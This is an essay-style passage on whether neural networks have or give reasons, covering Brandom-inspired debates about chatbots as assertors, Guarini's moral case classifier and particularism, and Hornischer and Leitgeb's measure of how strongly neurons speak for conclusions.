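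The sonar network raises the same question. Its accuracy on new echoes depended on how Gorman and Sejnowski split the data, and nobody knows how accurate it would be on a sea floor littered with oil drums, so no single figure measures its reliability. On Zalabardo's approach, the echoes that count most are those the network is likely to receive, which depends on where people install it. The network may then have a definite reliability in a particular job, but its users help determine it by choosing the job.

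### What the users of the sonar network can say

Suppose an operator relies on the network. When a colleague asks why she thinks the object is the metal cylinder, she can say that the network classified it that way, and that such networks classified roughly 90 percent of test echoes correctly. This is an epistemic reason, and she can defend it by explaining how Gorman and Sejnowski separated the training echoes from the test echoes. She can drop it if she learns that the object is neither their cylinder nor their rock.

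The operator can also combine the network's answer with other evidence. For example, she can take into account how common each object is, which the network cannot do. If the network gets 90 percent of echoes right for each object, it is nine times as likely to answer "cylinder" for a cylinder as for a rock. When the two are equally common, that answer makes a cylinder 90 percent likely. When there are nine rocks for every cylinder, the odds of a cylinder start at 1 to 9 and the answer multiplies them by nine, so a cylinder is only 50 percent likely.

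So the network gives its users a reason but has none of its own in Brandom's sense. A programmer could rename its outputs "ping" and "pong" without changing the arithmetic. The network's answer counts as a claim about a cylinder, rather than about slow decay or loud frequencies, only because the operator draws conclusions about a cylinder from it.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, also use a footnote of Brandom's to distinguish relying on a network from taking a colleague's word. We can infer from the parrot's squawk that something red is probably nearby, because squawks and red things go together. If a person says that something is red, we can use *what she says* as a premise, and not only the fact that she said it. We can also refer anyone who doubts it to her. An operator who passes on the network's answer has to respond to doubts herself.

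One might object that a network could imitate the connections between claims that the parrot lacks. A classifier with outputs for "scarlet", "red" and "green" could learn to give "red" whenever it gives "scarlet", and never to give "green" with either. Brandom's own account of how children learn strengthens this objection. He says that a child who learns to move from "green" to "coloured" is acquiring additional reliable responses, now to utterances as well. If that is how people learn to draw inferences, training on text could presumably teach a network many of them. The network would still lack endorsement, which in Brandom's account makes a speaker answerable for a claim.

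### Whether later AI systems give reasons

Chatbots built on large language models have learned a very large number of connections of this kind. If a user asks one why it gave an answer, it offers considerations in favour of the answer, and if she objects, it may defend the answer or take it back. It appears to do all three things that the reason-giving reading requires, whereas the sonar network can do none of them. Philosophers who start from the work of Sellars and Brandom disagree about whether appearing to do them is enough.

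Some writers regard all trained neural networks as elaborate tools. People speak of what a thermometer "says" without supposing that it has made a claim, and on this view the same is true of a program that checks photographs of skin for signs of cancer, even though it seems to make knowledge claims and doctors use its results as premises. Making a claim involves taking on a commitment to justify it, which a machine does not do. A doctor who tells her patient the result therefore has to be able to justify it herself.

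This argument is convincing for a skin classifier, because nobody can ask it a follow-up question. To extend the argument to chatbots, its defenders need to say what undertaking a commitment requires and then show that chatbots can't do it. They admit that nobody knows exactly which capacities are necessary, and some accept that a future machine might have them.

In *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, Marchettoni (2025) argues from Brandom's own theory that the extreme complexity of deep neural networks does not prevent systems built on them from being rational agents. Any system that can take part in Brandom's game can belong to what Sellars called the space of reasons, the practice of justifying what one says and answering challenges to it. Someone who thinks present systems are tools could accept this and still deny that any of them can take part in the game.

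To show that a chatbot can take part in the practice of giving reasons, Marchettoni would have to point to more than fluent answers. A participant keeps track of what it has claimed, and when it gives up a claim, it also gives up whatever it had inferred from that claim alone. Marchettoni thinks that seeing AI systems as participants reopens the debate about whether algorithms need to be transparent. One reason it might is that people do not usually inspect a colleague's brain before accepting her explanation. But a colleague can be wrong about why she believes something, and a chatbot presumably can be too.

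Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines cannot assert anything, because asserting is an act for which one is responsible and machines cannot be responsible for what they do. A machine's "assertions" can therefore justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. People seldom notice this, because somebody has usually vouched for the machine already. Sparrow and Flenady call it a "testimony gap" when nobody is willing or able to vouch for the machine.

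They think that machines cannot be responsible because nothing would count as a machine's feeling remorse or suffering punishment. We tell remorse from irritation by a person's face and voice, and machines do not have the right sort of expressive body. They acknowledge that this is controversial and say that any other ground for denying that machines are moral agents would serve equally well.

But the argument also depends on the premise that a speaker who cannot be *morally* responsible cannot be answerable for a claim either. In Brandom's game, the penalty for an indefensible claim may only be that others stop relying on what the speaker says, and people can already stop relying on a chatbot. Sparrow and Flenady would have to show that this penalty is not enough for answerability unless the speaker could also feel shame or deserve blame.

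If Sparrow and Flenady are right, nobody can get *testimony* from a machine by itself, but its output can still be evidence. They write that the "assertions" of machines, taken by themselves, "provide us with no reason for belief or action". This can sound stronger than it is, because they also allow that someone may watch a machine over time, conclude that it tracks something, and form beliefs accordingly. Black clouds are a reason to expect rain in the same way, though they assert nothing and nobody vouches for them.

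The practice of giving reasons does not require someone who vouches for a machine to explain fully how it works. It may be enough that a person with a record of sound judgement has watched the machine and found it reliable. But reliability does not settle every question about its use. If police arrest members of an over-policed minority because of a program's predictions, the community still has to ask whether the predictions justify the arrests, even if experts testify that the program works properly.

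Sparrow and Flenady add that ChatGPT could report that red things are coloured but could not stop when a light turned red, and they count this against its having the concept "red". That point applies to a program that only produces text. Driverless cars do stop at red lights, so putting a language model in control of one would answer the objection about action, leaving only the objection about responsibility.

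Sparrow and Flenady mention a 2021 book by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever as an alternative to their own approach. Cappelen and Dever accept that an AI system's outputs have conceptual content, but they doubt that studying the network's internal structure reveals its reasons. They think an output's meaning depends largely on the system's relations to things outside it, such as the people who built it and the data that shaped it. The case of the renamed outputs supports this, since nothing inside the sonar network determines that its answer is about cylinders.

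A network's internal workings may still be relevant. Torres-Moreno and Gordon's two units relied on different patterns in the echoes, and this could be seen only in their weights. A feature that made no difference to an answer is a poor candidate for the reason behind it, whatever a reason is. Cappelen and Dever would have to show that relations to the outside world can determine which consideration a system acted on, as well as what its outputs mean.

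The most recent contributions mostly argue against treating machines as participants in the practice of giving reasons. Kublikowski (2025) uses Brandom's notions of commitment and entitlement to argue that human intelligence is distinctive. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* (2026) calls the output of language models simulated assertions. It concludes that sophisticated behaviour alone cannot make a system a participant, because participants need a normative status that current models lack.

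Whether a simulation falls short depends on what is simulated. A simulated storm makes nobody wet, but a computer that beats someone at chess has really won. If assertion is a move in a game, as Brandom says, then a simulated assertion falls short only if some further feature makes assertion more like the storm. The *Commentary* finds this feature in the speaker's status, but for Brandom that status is itself social. He compares asking when a child's words count as claims to asking when a signature commits someone to thirty years of loan payments. A community may let a 22-year-old sign and refuse a 17-year-old who understands the loan better, without making any mistake about the facts.

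On Brandom's account, people could not bring chatbots into the game of giving and asking for reasons simply by deciding to hold them to what they say. A speaker must also be good enough at anticipating and fulfilling her responsibilities, so her behaviour matters, particularly over time. A chatbot may take back a claim when one user objects and then make the same claim to another an hour later, which would soon lose a person her standing.

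Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* (2026), applies Brandom's standard to a short answer that the language model Claude Sonnet gave when asked whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He finds that the answer stays coherent but that the model does not clearly take responsibility for withdrawing anything, and he concludes that it is a tool and not yet a clear participant. This is weak evidence, because one short answer gives a speaker hardly any occasion to withdraw a claim. A better test would have the model draw several conclusions from a claim, then undermine the claim and check which conclusions the model gave up, both in that conversation and in later ones.

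Passing this test would not make a model's internal features its reasons. Chicken-sexers take part in the practice of giving reasons as fully as anyone, but if Horsey is right, cues they cannot report still determine many of their decisions. When an expert defends such a decision, he cites his training or his record. The cue helps to explain why he is reliable, but he does not offer it as a reason, and he could not withdraw it if someone showed that it was misleading. A feature inside a language model could likewise help to explain why the model is reliable without being one of the reasons it gives.

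## Reasons that change with context: networks trained on moral cases

Slow decay counts towards "metal" unless something outweighs or undercuts it, but what some reasons support depends on the context. If a truthful friend says that it is raining, her words are a reason to believe it, but if she always says the opposite of what she thinks, the same words are a reason to believe that it is dry. An input to a network can also push the answer one way in some cases and the other way in others. Philosophers have argued about such reasons mostly in ethics, where Jonathan Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how people could learn right from wrong without principles.

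### Holism and particularism

Holism about reasons is the view that a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or may count the opposite way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. Its humour may count for making it, against making it, or not at all, depending on the company. Holists distinguish the reason from the conditions that affect it. An audience that likes jokes enables the humour to be a reason, and a gloomy mood may make it a stronger one. Atomism is the opposing view that a reason always counts the same way, though other reasons may outweigh it.

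In *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*, Levine repeats Dancy's example of returning something you have borrowed, which is usually good but is wrong if you learn that the lender stole it. An atomist could say that having borrowed it still counts a little in favour of returning it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives an example that is harder for the atomist. In a bluffing game, the fact that a statement is a lie seems to count in favour of making it, because lying makes the game more fun. The atomist can insist that the lie still counts against making the statement and that the players' pleasure outweighs it, but holists will answer that he is assuming what he has to prove.

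These reasons for acting also bear on belief. Whatever makes an act wrong is a reason to believe that it is wrong, and when a network sorts acts into permissible and impermissible, its output is a classification of whether each act is wrong.

Dancy used holism to support particularism, the view that moral thought and judgement do not depend on a supply of moral principles. But Cullity (2018) points out that the two claims are logically independent, and that some philosophers hold one and reject the other. A principle can specify when a feature counts in favour of an act and when it does not. Kant, on one reading, thought that someone's happiness counts in favour of an act if the act is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing. So even if a network's features counted for an act in some cases and against it in others, the network might still have learned something that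 a principle could express.

### The shared-pattern argument

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that particularists cannot explain how anyone learns a word like "right". They begin with someone who hears that a man broke a promise and judges that he acted wrongly. When she learns that he had to break it to save a life, she decides he acted rightly. When she learns that many more people died as a result, she returns to her first verdict.

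Her verdict changes only when her information does. Most philosophers on both sides accept that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. In theory, then, there is a list that pairs every complete description of a situation with the correct verdict. Nobody in the debate counts this list as a principle, because it would be enormously long and full of irrelevant detail, and it would not help explain why anything is right.

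The argument therefore depends on its next step, which is about learning. A child hears adults call a limited number of acts right, and later applies the word to acts she has never come across. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think she can do this only if the acts have something in common that she has latched on to. A statement linking this common element to rightness would be a moral principle, even if nobody had yet managed to write it down. (A sceptic about rule-following would ask what makes her later uses correct, but the argument takes it for granted that she is competent.)

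In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, which came out before the objection was published, Dancy (1999) replied that the conclusion does not follow. He appealed to the prototype theory of concepts. On this theory, children learn the word "bird" by picking up properties typical of birds, such as feathers and flight, and can then apply it to a penguin because a penguin has enough of them. The things a word applies to therefore need not all share any one property.

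But having enough of the typical properties is itself a pattern. Suppose feathers score 3, wings 2, a beak 2 and flight 1, and anything that scores at least 4 is a bird. A penguin scores 7, a chick without feathers 4, and a bat 3. A single unit with no hidden layer could apply this short rule. The rule is also an odd model for a holist, because each property always counts in the same direction.

Dancy's suggestion about neural networks seems more promising. As the philosopher Marcello Guarini reports it, networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without substantive moral rules. A network uses rules to compute its activations and adjust its weights, but none are about killing or promises.

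This would show that a learner need not be given a principle or be able to state one. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can accept both points. They claim only that the cases share a pattern, and a trained network applies one finite set of weights to every case. Dancy also argued that if holism is true, any principles that fitted the moral facts would be "cosmic accidents". That argument does not carry over to a network, whatever its merits in ethics, because a formula that fits all the network's answers may describe how the weights produce them.

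Dancy could still deny that the weights amount to a principle. According to Chappell's (2005) review of *Ethics without Principles*, Dancy requires principles to determine and explain the moral status of every act, to be learnable, and to guide people in new cases. A table of several hundred weights determines an answer for every input, but nobody could use it as a guide, and it hardly explains why an act is wrong. The dispute then depends on whether someone can describe what the network has learned more briefly.

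### Guarini's moral classifier

Guarini looked for such a description in a network he called the Moral Case Classifier. It has 8 input units, 24 hidden units and one output unit, and he trained it to output 1 for permissible acts and −1 for impermissible ones. In each case, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die. The cases draw on six motives, such as revenge, and eight consequences, such as the suffering of many innocent people.

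The network receives a description one phrase at a time. After each phrase, it copies the activations of its hidden units to 24 context units, which feed them back to the hidden units along with the next phrase. This makes it a simple recurrent network, and its final state can depend on the whole description.

Guarini trained the network in two ways. In one, the target output stayed at zero until the description of the case was complete. In the other, called subcase training, the network also had to classify the case while the description was still coming in. Subcase training was always faster, and it sometimes succeeded where the other method failed. In the main simulations, Guarini used subcase training with 59 training cases and 267 test cases, and he could not get the network to train reliably with fewer than 24 hidden units.

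Some of the cases resemble an example of Judith Jarvis Thomson's. You wake to find that kidnappers have connected you to a violinist, who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Thomson compared disconnecting yourself with abortion after rape, though some people object that the first is allowing someone to die and the second is killing. Guarini trained the network to classify allowing a death as permissible if it freed the agent from an imposed burden, and killing for the same result as impermissible. The network classified all 37 cases of each kind this way, 4 from the training set and 33 from the test set.

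He then varied the descriptions. For "Jack kills Jill", with no motive or consequence, the answer was "impermissible". He also replaced the verb with an input pattern that the network had never received, so that the description amounted to "Jill *blank* Jack and freedom from imposed burden results". The answer was "permissible". He concluded that killing counts towards "impermissible", that freedom from a burden counts towards "permissible", and that killing outweighs freedom when both are present. (One passage in his paper has the combined case coming out permissible, but this must be a slip, given the counts above.)

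Both tests are imperfect. Many longer descriptions begin with "Jack kills Jill", so subcase training may have exposed the network to it. And a pattern the network has never received still affects the hidden units in some way, so it isn't equivalent to having no verb.

### What the hidden units showed

Once the network has processed a complete description of a case, its 24 hidden activations can be treated as a point in 24-dimensional space. Guarini analyzed these points with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The permissible and impermissible cases separated neatly along the direction of greatest variation. This is not very surprising, because the output unit uses a single weighted sum of the hidden activations, so a network that classifies well must separate the cases along some direction.

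In general, killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents moved a case further towards the impermissible end of this direction. Self-defence, freedom from an imposed burden and the relief of extreme suffering moved it the other way. The fifth direction picked out permissible cases that involved freedom from a burden or saving many innocent lives, and cases with both scored higher still.

Guarini describes this in terms of contributory standards. Under a contributory standard, a feature counts in a particular direction but doesn't necessarily settle the verdict. In the weak form he prefers, the direction is constant but the strength can vary with the other features. He contrasts this with extreme holism, on which killing to escape a burden counts only as a whole and its parts contribute nothing separately. He argues that if this were true of the network, it would be a mystery why adding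 killing or freedom to a description moves the case in such a regular way.

He makes a similar argument about people. Suppose a large man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, and the people trapped behind him can get out only by killing him. Morally, this is more like a case where they must wound him badly than a case where they only have to ask him to push harder. That would be hard to explain if saving many lives cancelled the badness of killing. So killing seems to still count against the act even when saving lives outweighs it. This is a good reply to someone who thinks the badness vanishes in the cave, but it leaves open whether some features count for an act in one case and against it in another.

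The network classified a killing that freed the agent from a burden as impermissible. Guarini was puzzled to find that this case lay closer to the average permissible case than to the average impermissible one. His explanation is that freedom outweighs killing in the hidden layer, and that the weights to the output unit then reverse the balance.

A less interesting possible explanation is that the killing counts as close to the permissible cases only because they vary more. He used Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how spread out each group is. In one dimension, it is the distance from the group's average divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the permissible cases average 0 with a standard deviation of 3, and the impermissible cases average 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A case at 3.5 is then about 1.2 from the permissible group and 3 from the impermissible group,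 even though 3.5 is closer to the impermissible average.

The distance also depends on every direction in the hidden space, including any that do not affect the output. Guarini accepts that another measure might give different results, and says that contributory standards do not depend on this measure. But his claim that the balance shifts between the layers needs more support. An experimenter could provide that support by changing the hidden activity along particular directions and observing the output.

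The experiments also cannot show whether moral reasons themselves are holistic, because Guarini supplied the morally relevant features as inputs and chose the labels. If his labels reflected the view that killing always counts against an act, a network that learned them would probably treat killing the same way. A network trained on labels that made killing count in favour of some acts might have learned that instead.

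### Why the reasons are only implicit

In *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (2013), Guarini describes the network's hidden space as structured by implicit reasons. He means that features such as killing contribute in regular ways to a case's position in that space, although no unit contains the statement "killing counts against an act". He also says that the network on its own cannot represent reasons explicitly or offer them to itself or to others. It has one output, and nothing in it explicitly represents the contribution of killing.

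He imagines a second system that reads the first network's hidden activity, works out what each feature contributes and uses the result in arguments. This would make the standards explicit, but the second system could get them wrong. There could then be unexpected mismatches between the standards it states and the first network's classifications. People are in a similar position when they find that a principle they sincerely hold does not match their judgements about cases.

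Not every regularity could become explicit in this way. Guarini calls a standard surveyable if it is short and simple enough for someone to use in reasoning. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), he notes that an account of what makes cases similar might be too long for this, and so could play no part in asking for and giving reasons. He also considers a compromise between particularists and their opponents. A network's features might have strong general tendencies that the network could not do without, while the full list of exceptions was too long for anyone to state. He does not think his small classifier is like that, but a larger one could be.

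"Implicit reason" is a reasonable label for a contribution that a second system could turn into a stated reason, but it should not suggest that the network already has the reason in a stronger sense. Guarini's evidence supports the view that features are causes, since changing a feature changed the answer. It also shows that their influence is orderly, but that doesn't establish that the network has reasons in the stronger sense, because temperature has an orderly influence on a thermometer too.

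### A feature that changes sides

Guarini's results include no clear case of a feature that changes sides, but it takes only one hidden unit to produce one. Let L be 1 if a statement is a lie and 0 if it is not, and let G be 1 if the speaker is playing a bluffing game and 0 if not. The score is positive if the network favours making the statement and negative if it opposes it:

h = ReLU(L + G − 1)

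score = −L + 2h

| Lie (L) | Game (G) | Hidden unit (h) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A lie lowers the score by 1 outside a game but raises it by 1 in a game. As with undercutting, a weighted sum of the inputs alone cannot produce this reversal, so the network needs a hidden unit.

Guarini argues that a learner could not generalise if features had no tendencies beyond the cases in which it had met them, because it would have to store every case separately. This holds for features that behave irregularly. But this network would correctly handle a new lie in a new game, because the reversal is regular. Guarini can agree, since he allows a standard to include conditions if there are few enough to use.

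The table looks like holism in miniature, but the formula behind it fits atomism at least as well. The lie contributes −1 in every case, and in a game the hidden unit adds 2, which outweighs it. This is what the stubborn atomist said about bluffing. Another network gives the same four scores in a different way:

h₁ = ReLU(L − G)

h₂ = ReLU(L + G − 1)

score = −h₁ + h₂

Here h₁ is active only for lies outside a game, and h₂ only for lies in one. An atomist might say these are two larger reasons, "lying when nobody is playing", which always counts against, and "bluffing in a game", which always counts in favour. Roger Crisp and Joseph Raz, among others, have defended atomism by building the context into the reason in this way. The drawback is that very detailed reasons seldom occur twice.

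An experimenter could tell the two networks apart by setting a hidden unit to zero while the input describes a lie in a game. Setting h to zero in the first network changes the score from 1 to −1, while setting h₂ to zero in the second changes it to 0. Neither result favours holism, because a holist can describe both networks by saying that lying is the reason and the game reverses it. The experiment shows how each network computes its score, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, which is about what to count as the reason and what as its background.

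An input's effect can reverse with context even if the input is not a reason. A warm room makes a thermostat turn the equipment off in heating mode and on in cooling mode. The effect of warmth depends on context as completely as the effect of lying does in the table, yet nobody concludes that warmth is a reason the thermostat has. A nonlinear function is enough to produce the reversal. Holism is a view about how reasons behave, so it applies to a network's features only if there is some other ground for calling them reasons.

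On the responsiveness reading, that ground would be that the feature switches from favoring one verdict to favoring the other when, and because, its bearing on the verdict changes. Lying in a bluffing game is acceptable because the players have agreed to it, but a network trained on descriptions of ordinary games might have learned to respond to the mention of cards instead. An experimenter could test for this by describing to the network a card game in which one player believes that everyone is telling the truth, and then a group of people who have agreed to bluff each other without cards. The networks above could not pass this test, because their only information about the situation is G, which does not specify who has agreed to what.

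Guarini's classifier has a similar limit. He imagines someone who already thinks rape and slavery are wrong and then learns the concept of autonomy. She may suddenly see the two as much more alike, because both violate autonomy. The classifier has no input for autonomy, so someone would have to write new descriptions and train it further before the concept could affect its answers.

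## Computing how strongly a neuron speaks for a conclusion

Guarini imagined a second system that would read his classifier's hidden activity and work out what each feature contributes to a verdict. Hornischer and Leitgeb, who compare reasons to forces, have a formula that does part of this for any network. It gives each neuron (their word for a unit) a number for how strongly it speaks for a given conclusion. They offer the formula as a first step in a programme David Chalmers set out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

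### Interpreting a system in propositions

Chalmers wants researchers to identify an AI system's propositional attitudes, which are attitudes such as belief, desire or a degree of confidence towards something that can be true or false. He thinks it is not enough to know which concepts are active inside the system, because if "kill" and "humans" are both active, it might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition is not enough either, because a system that represents lenders as refusing loans to some group might believe that this happens or have it as a goal.

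His long-term aim is a "thought log" that lists a system's attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then 80 percent confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. An extension he calls reason logging would also link each attitude to any earlier one that played a substantial role in forming it. In the chess log, it would link the confidence in the queen move to the goal of making that move.

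To write such a log, someone has to decide what a pattern of activity represents. According to Chalmers, most philosophical theories of representation rely on information (what the activity correlates with), use (what the activity causes), or both. He describes a network that researchers trained to play the board game Othello. Using probes, they could tell from its activity whether a black piece was on a given square, which is evidence of information. When they changed the activity to match a white piece, the network made moves that suited a white piece, which is evidence of use.

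But a probe of this kind finds only propositions that someone chose beforehand, and training it requires knowing when each proposition is true. Chalmers wrote in 2025 that the field had no broad and reliable techniques yet.

### From activations to strengths

To apply Hornischer and Leitgeb's method, a researcher first chooses a finite set of situations in which the network could operate, such as 1,024 labelled images, and gives each one a prior probability, usually the same for all. A proposition is the set of situations in which it is true, so "the echo came from the cylinder" is the set of cylinder echoes.

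She then runs the network on every situation and records the neuron's activation each time. This list of activations is the neuron's reasons vector. Getting it takes no extra training, whereas a sparse autoencoder has to learn its features. If r(w) is the activation in situation w and b(w) is the prior probability of w, the updated probability is

b′(w) = b(w) e^r(w) / Σ b(v) e^r(v)

where the sum runs over all situations v and makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Situations in which the neuron is more active become more probable. The strength with which the neuron speaks for a proposition A is half the natural logarithm of the change in the odds of A:

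D = ½ log [ (b′(A) / b′(not A)) / (b(A) / b(not A)) ]

A positive number means that the neuron speaks for A, and a negative number means that it speaks against A.

Suppose there are four equally probable echoes, two from the cylinder and two from the rock:

| Echo | Activation | e^activation | Prior probability | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder 1 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Cylinder 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
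| Rock 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Rock 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The odds of "cylinder" start at 1 and rise to (e² + e) / 2, or about 5.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 83 percent. Half the natural logarithm of 5.05 is about 0.81, so the neuron speaks for "cylinder" with strength 0.81.

The factor of 1/2 in the formula sets the unit of strength. In a later version of their paper, Hornischer and Leitgeb define the elementary reason for A as the vector that is +1 wherever A is true and −1 everywhere else. This reason multiplies the odds of A by e², so its strength is 1.

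The same vector gives a strength for every proposition that is true in some of the situations and false in others. If the first echo of each kind came from a morning session, the neuron also speaks for "recorded in the morning", with strength 0.41. The method can therefore describe a polysemantic neuron without limiting it to a single label.

The formula comes from Leitgeb's theory of normative reasons for belief, which he takes to be facts that count in favour of a belief with a certain numerical strength. *The Additive Logic of Epistemic Reasons* proposes axioms for these reasons, and any two ways of satisfying the axioms differ only in the unit of strength. Leitgeb's *Curriculum Vitae and List of Publications* (2026) lists a simplified version of the theory as forthcoming in the journal *Erkenntnis*.

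A positive strength shows only that the odds of the conclusion go up. The blog post *Nair on adding up reasons* gives the example of learning that a coin is biased 60:40 towards heads. For someone who had thought the coin fair, this raises the odds of heads from 1 to 1.5, a strength of 0.20, but she still shouldn't believe that the coin will land heads. The post concludes that the bias is a reason for that belief in one sense but not in another. Hornischer and Leitgeb's number measures only the first sense.

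### Adding neurons together

To interpret a group of neurons, Hornischer and Leitgeb add their vectors entry by entry. This gives the same result as updating on one neuron and then on the next, because e^x times e^y is e^(x + y).

The strengths themselves do not add up in this way. Suppose a second neuron has activations 0, 1, 0 and 1 for the same four echoes. It is equally active for one echo of each kind, so its strength for "cylinder" is zero. But adding its vector to the first neuron's gives 2, 2, 0 and 1, which lowers the strength from 0.81 to 0.69. The strength falls because the second neuron raises the total for the rock echoes by a larger proportion than the total for the cylinder echoes.

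Duplicate neurons cause more trouble. Two copies of the first neuron have the combined vector 4, 2, 0 and 0, which raises "cylinder" to 97 percent, compared with 83 percent for one copy. (The paper calls the result a convex combination, or weighted average, of the separate updates. That can't mean an ordinary average, which would stay at 83 percent.) Hearing the same weather forecast on two radios does not give someone twice as much reason to expect rain. Leitgeb guards against such double counting by adding the strengths of direct reasons only when the reasons do not overlap. The paper's method adds the vectors of neurons in the same layer even though those neurons often respond to much the same things.

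This is easier to defend as a description of a network than as an assessment of evidence. If two neurons are identical, a network that sums weighted activations adds the contributions of both, even if the second provides no further evidence.

Philosophers have also objected to adding up reasons in general. Keeling argues in *A dilemma for reasons additivity* that a model that sums the weights of reasons for action can accommodate cases where either of two factors is enough, or cases where both are necessary, but not both kinds. The dilemma seems less threatening for neurons, because a network can have a hidden unit that is active only when both factors are present, and the method treats that unit as a reason in its own right.

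### Handwritten digits

Hornischer and Leitgeb first tried the method on LeNet, a classic design for recognising handwritten digits. Their network got more than 99 percent of new images right. They used 1,024 of these images as the situations and computed how strongly each neuron spoke for each digit. The strengths were fairly low in the early layers and higher in the later ones. Each of the ten output neurons spoke strongly for its own digit and against the others. One neuron spoke for "this is a 3" with strength 2.36, which multiplies the odds by about 112. If one image in ten shows a 3, that raises the probability of a 3 from 10 percent to about 93 percent.

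To test whether the strengths predicted the network's behaviour, they picked the 20 neurons in a hidden layer of 128 that spoke most strongly against the digit in the image. They replaced each neuron's activation a with m − 3a, where m is that neuron's average activation. For every digit except 1, this changed the network's answer in every case.

They also tried to make the network answer with a digit of their choice. They showed it images of other digits, took the 20 neurons that spoke most strongly for the chosen digit, and set them to m − 5a. This worked about 60 percent of the time for all digits except 3, 4 and 9.

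The first of these results is weaker evidence than it seems, because any wrong answer counted as a success, the changes were large, and Hornischer and Leitgeb do not report the effect of doing the same to 20 randomly chosen neurons. The success with chosen digits is more convincing, because a network that was merely disrupted and output one of the other nine digits at random would produce the chosen one about 11 percent of the time.

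They also found that images of the same digit produced similar activity in that hidden layer, though not in the first layer. They took this as evidence that the network's reasons match the structure of the data. The evidence is weak because, as with Guarini's classifier, a network that classifies well will almost inevitably separate its cases.

### Training a network to have better reasons

If the strengths measure how good a network's reasons are, it should be possible to improve them by training. Hornischer and Leitgeb added a second term to the usual measure of error:

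Σ e^(−D)

The sum runs over the ten digits, and D is how strongly each output neuron speaks for its own digit. Accuracy hardly changed (99.12 percent, against 99.11 percent for a copy trained in the usual way), but attempts to change the answer to a chosen digit now succeeded between 60 and 80 percent of the time for every digit.

The network also became more resistant to attack. A standard attack called FGSM adds a little noise to each image, calculated to increase the network's error. At one noise level the network got 78.6 percent of the images right, compared with 69.9 percent for the copy. At a higher level the figures were 44.6 and 27.1 percent.

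Better reasons probably do not explain this. Hornischer and Leitgeb tried another training term, which pushed each output neuron's vector towards the elementary reason for its digit. This improved the interventions much more than the first term did, to well above 90 percent for every digit except 2, but it gave no protection against the attack. Perhaps the first term helps because it rewards large gaps between the outputs, and very large gaps can flatten the slope that FGSM follows. Other kinds of attack would test this explanation, and the paper lists them as future work.

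They then turned to fairness. Networks used ten census facts, including sex, to predict whether people in Alabama earned more than $25,000 or more than $50,000. Hornischer and Leitgeb compared how strongly the output neuron spoke for a prediction of higher income among men and among women, and trained networks to reduce the difference. For $25,000, the difference shrank and nothing else got worse. For $50,000, there was no difference even without the extra training, which improved only disparate impact, a comparison of the shares of men and women who receive the favourable prediction.

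A difference of zero does not guarantee that men and women receive favourable predictions at similar rates. Suppose the output is always +1 or −1, and the network predicts a higher income for 90 percent of men and 10 percent of women. Within each group, the output multiplies the odds of the favourable prediction by e². The strength is therefore 1 for both groups, so the difference is zero and the network counts as perfectly fair by this measure.

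### Film reviews and a small language model

Hornischer and Leitgeb also used the method to find neurons for sentiment in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model small enough to run on a laptop. The situations were 1,024 sentences from film reviews. An automatic tool picked the 25 most positive and the 25 most negative sentences, and these two sets were the propositions.

They tested the neurons on 500 other sentences, and the model classified 91.2 percent of these correctly. In the last layer, they reversed and enlarged the activations of the five neurons that spoke most strongly for positive sentiment, and set the activations of the five that spoke most strongly against it to their averages. This turned 97.9 percent of the correct "positive" answers into "negative". The corresponding intervention for negative sentiment changed 98.6 percent of the correct "negative" answers.

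There were only two possible answers, and again no comparison with random neurons. However, the neurons affected the answer even when its form changed, which makes the result more impressive. The model was supposed to answer with "positive" or "negative" in the prompts used to identify the neurons, and with the letter a or b in the test prompts.

The model's free writing changed too, though not always as hoped. When asked about the film *Titanic*, the model normally gave a bland description. Raising the positivity neurons produced a sentence that called the film one of cinema's greatest achievements. Raising the negativity neurons produced a reply that began, in the version Hornischer and Leitgeb print, "Based on varying interpretations and general sentiments". That is vague rather than critical, but over 100 attempts the automatic tool scored the replies as more negative on average.

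### A neuron that does nothing

The formula for strength uses a neuron's activations but not its outgoing connections, so in Chalmers's terms it measures information but not use. In the four-echo example, cutting all of the neuron's outgoing connections would stop the network from using it, but the neuron would still speak for "cylinder" with strength 0.81.

Something close to this happens in real models. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two features of a language model that respond to the word "green". Both were active when someone asked the colour of grass, but suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature mattered for a different question, about the code that web pages use for green. A researcher who computed strengths for "this text is about green" would probably get high numbers for both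 features, and could not tell from them which one the answer about grass depended on.

Hornischer and Leitgeb can reasonably reply that they treat strengths as hypotheses about what neurons do and test them by intervening. A neuron with no outgoing connections would fail the test. But then the intervention, not the strength, shows that the network uses a neuron. They also changed 20 neurons at once (ten in the language model), so the test could have missed a few idle ones.

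The formula also leaves out the connection weights. In a network with ReLU units, doubling a neuron's activations and halving its outgoing weights leaves every answer the same. But it changes the example neuron's vector to 4, 2, 0 and 0, which raises its strength for "cylinder" from 0.81 to 1.72. Leitgeb's axioms allow any unit of strength, as long as all neurons share it. Without a common unit, it is hard to say which of two neurons supports a digit more strongly.

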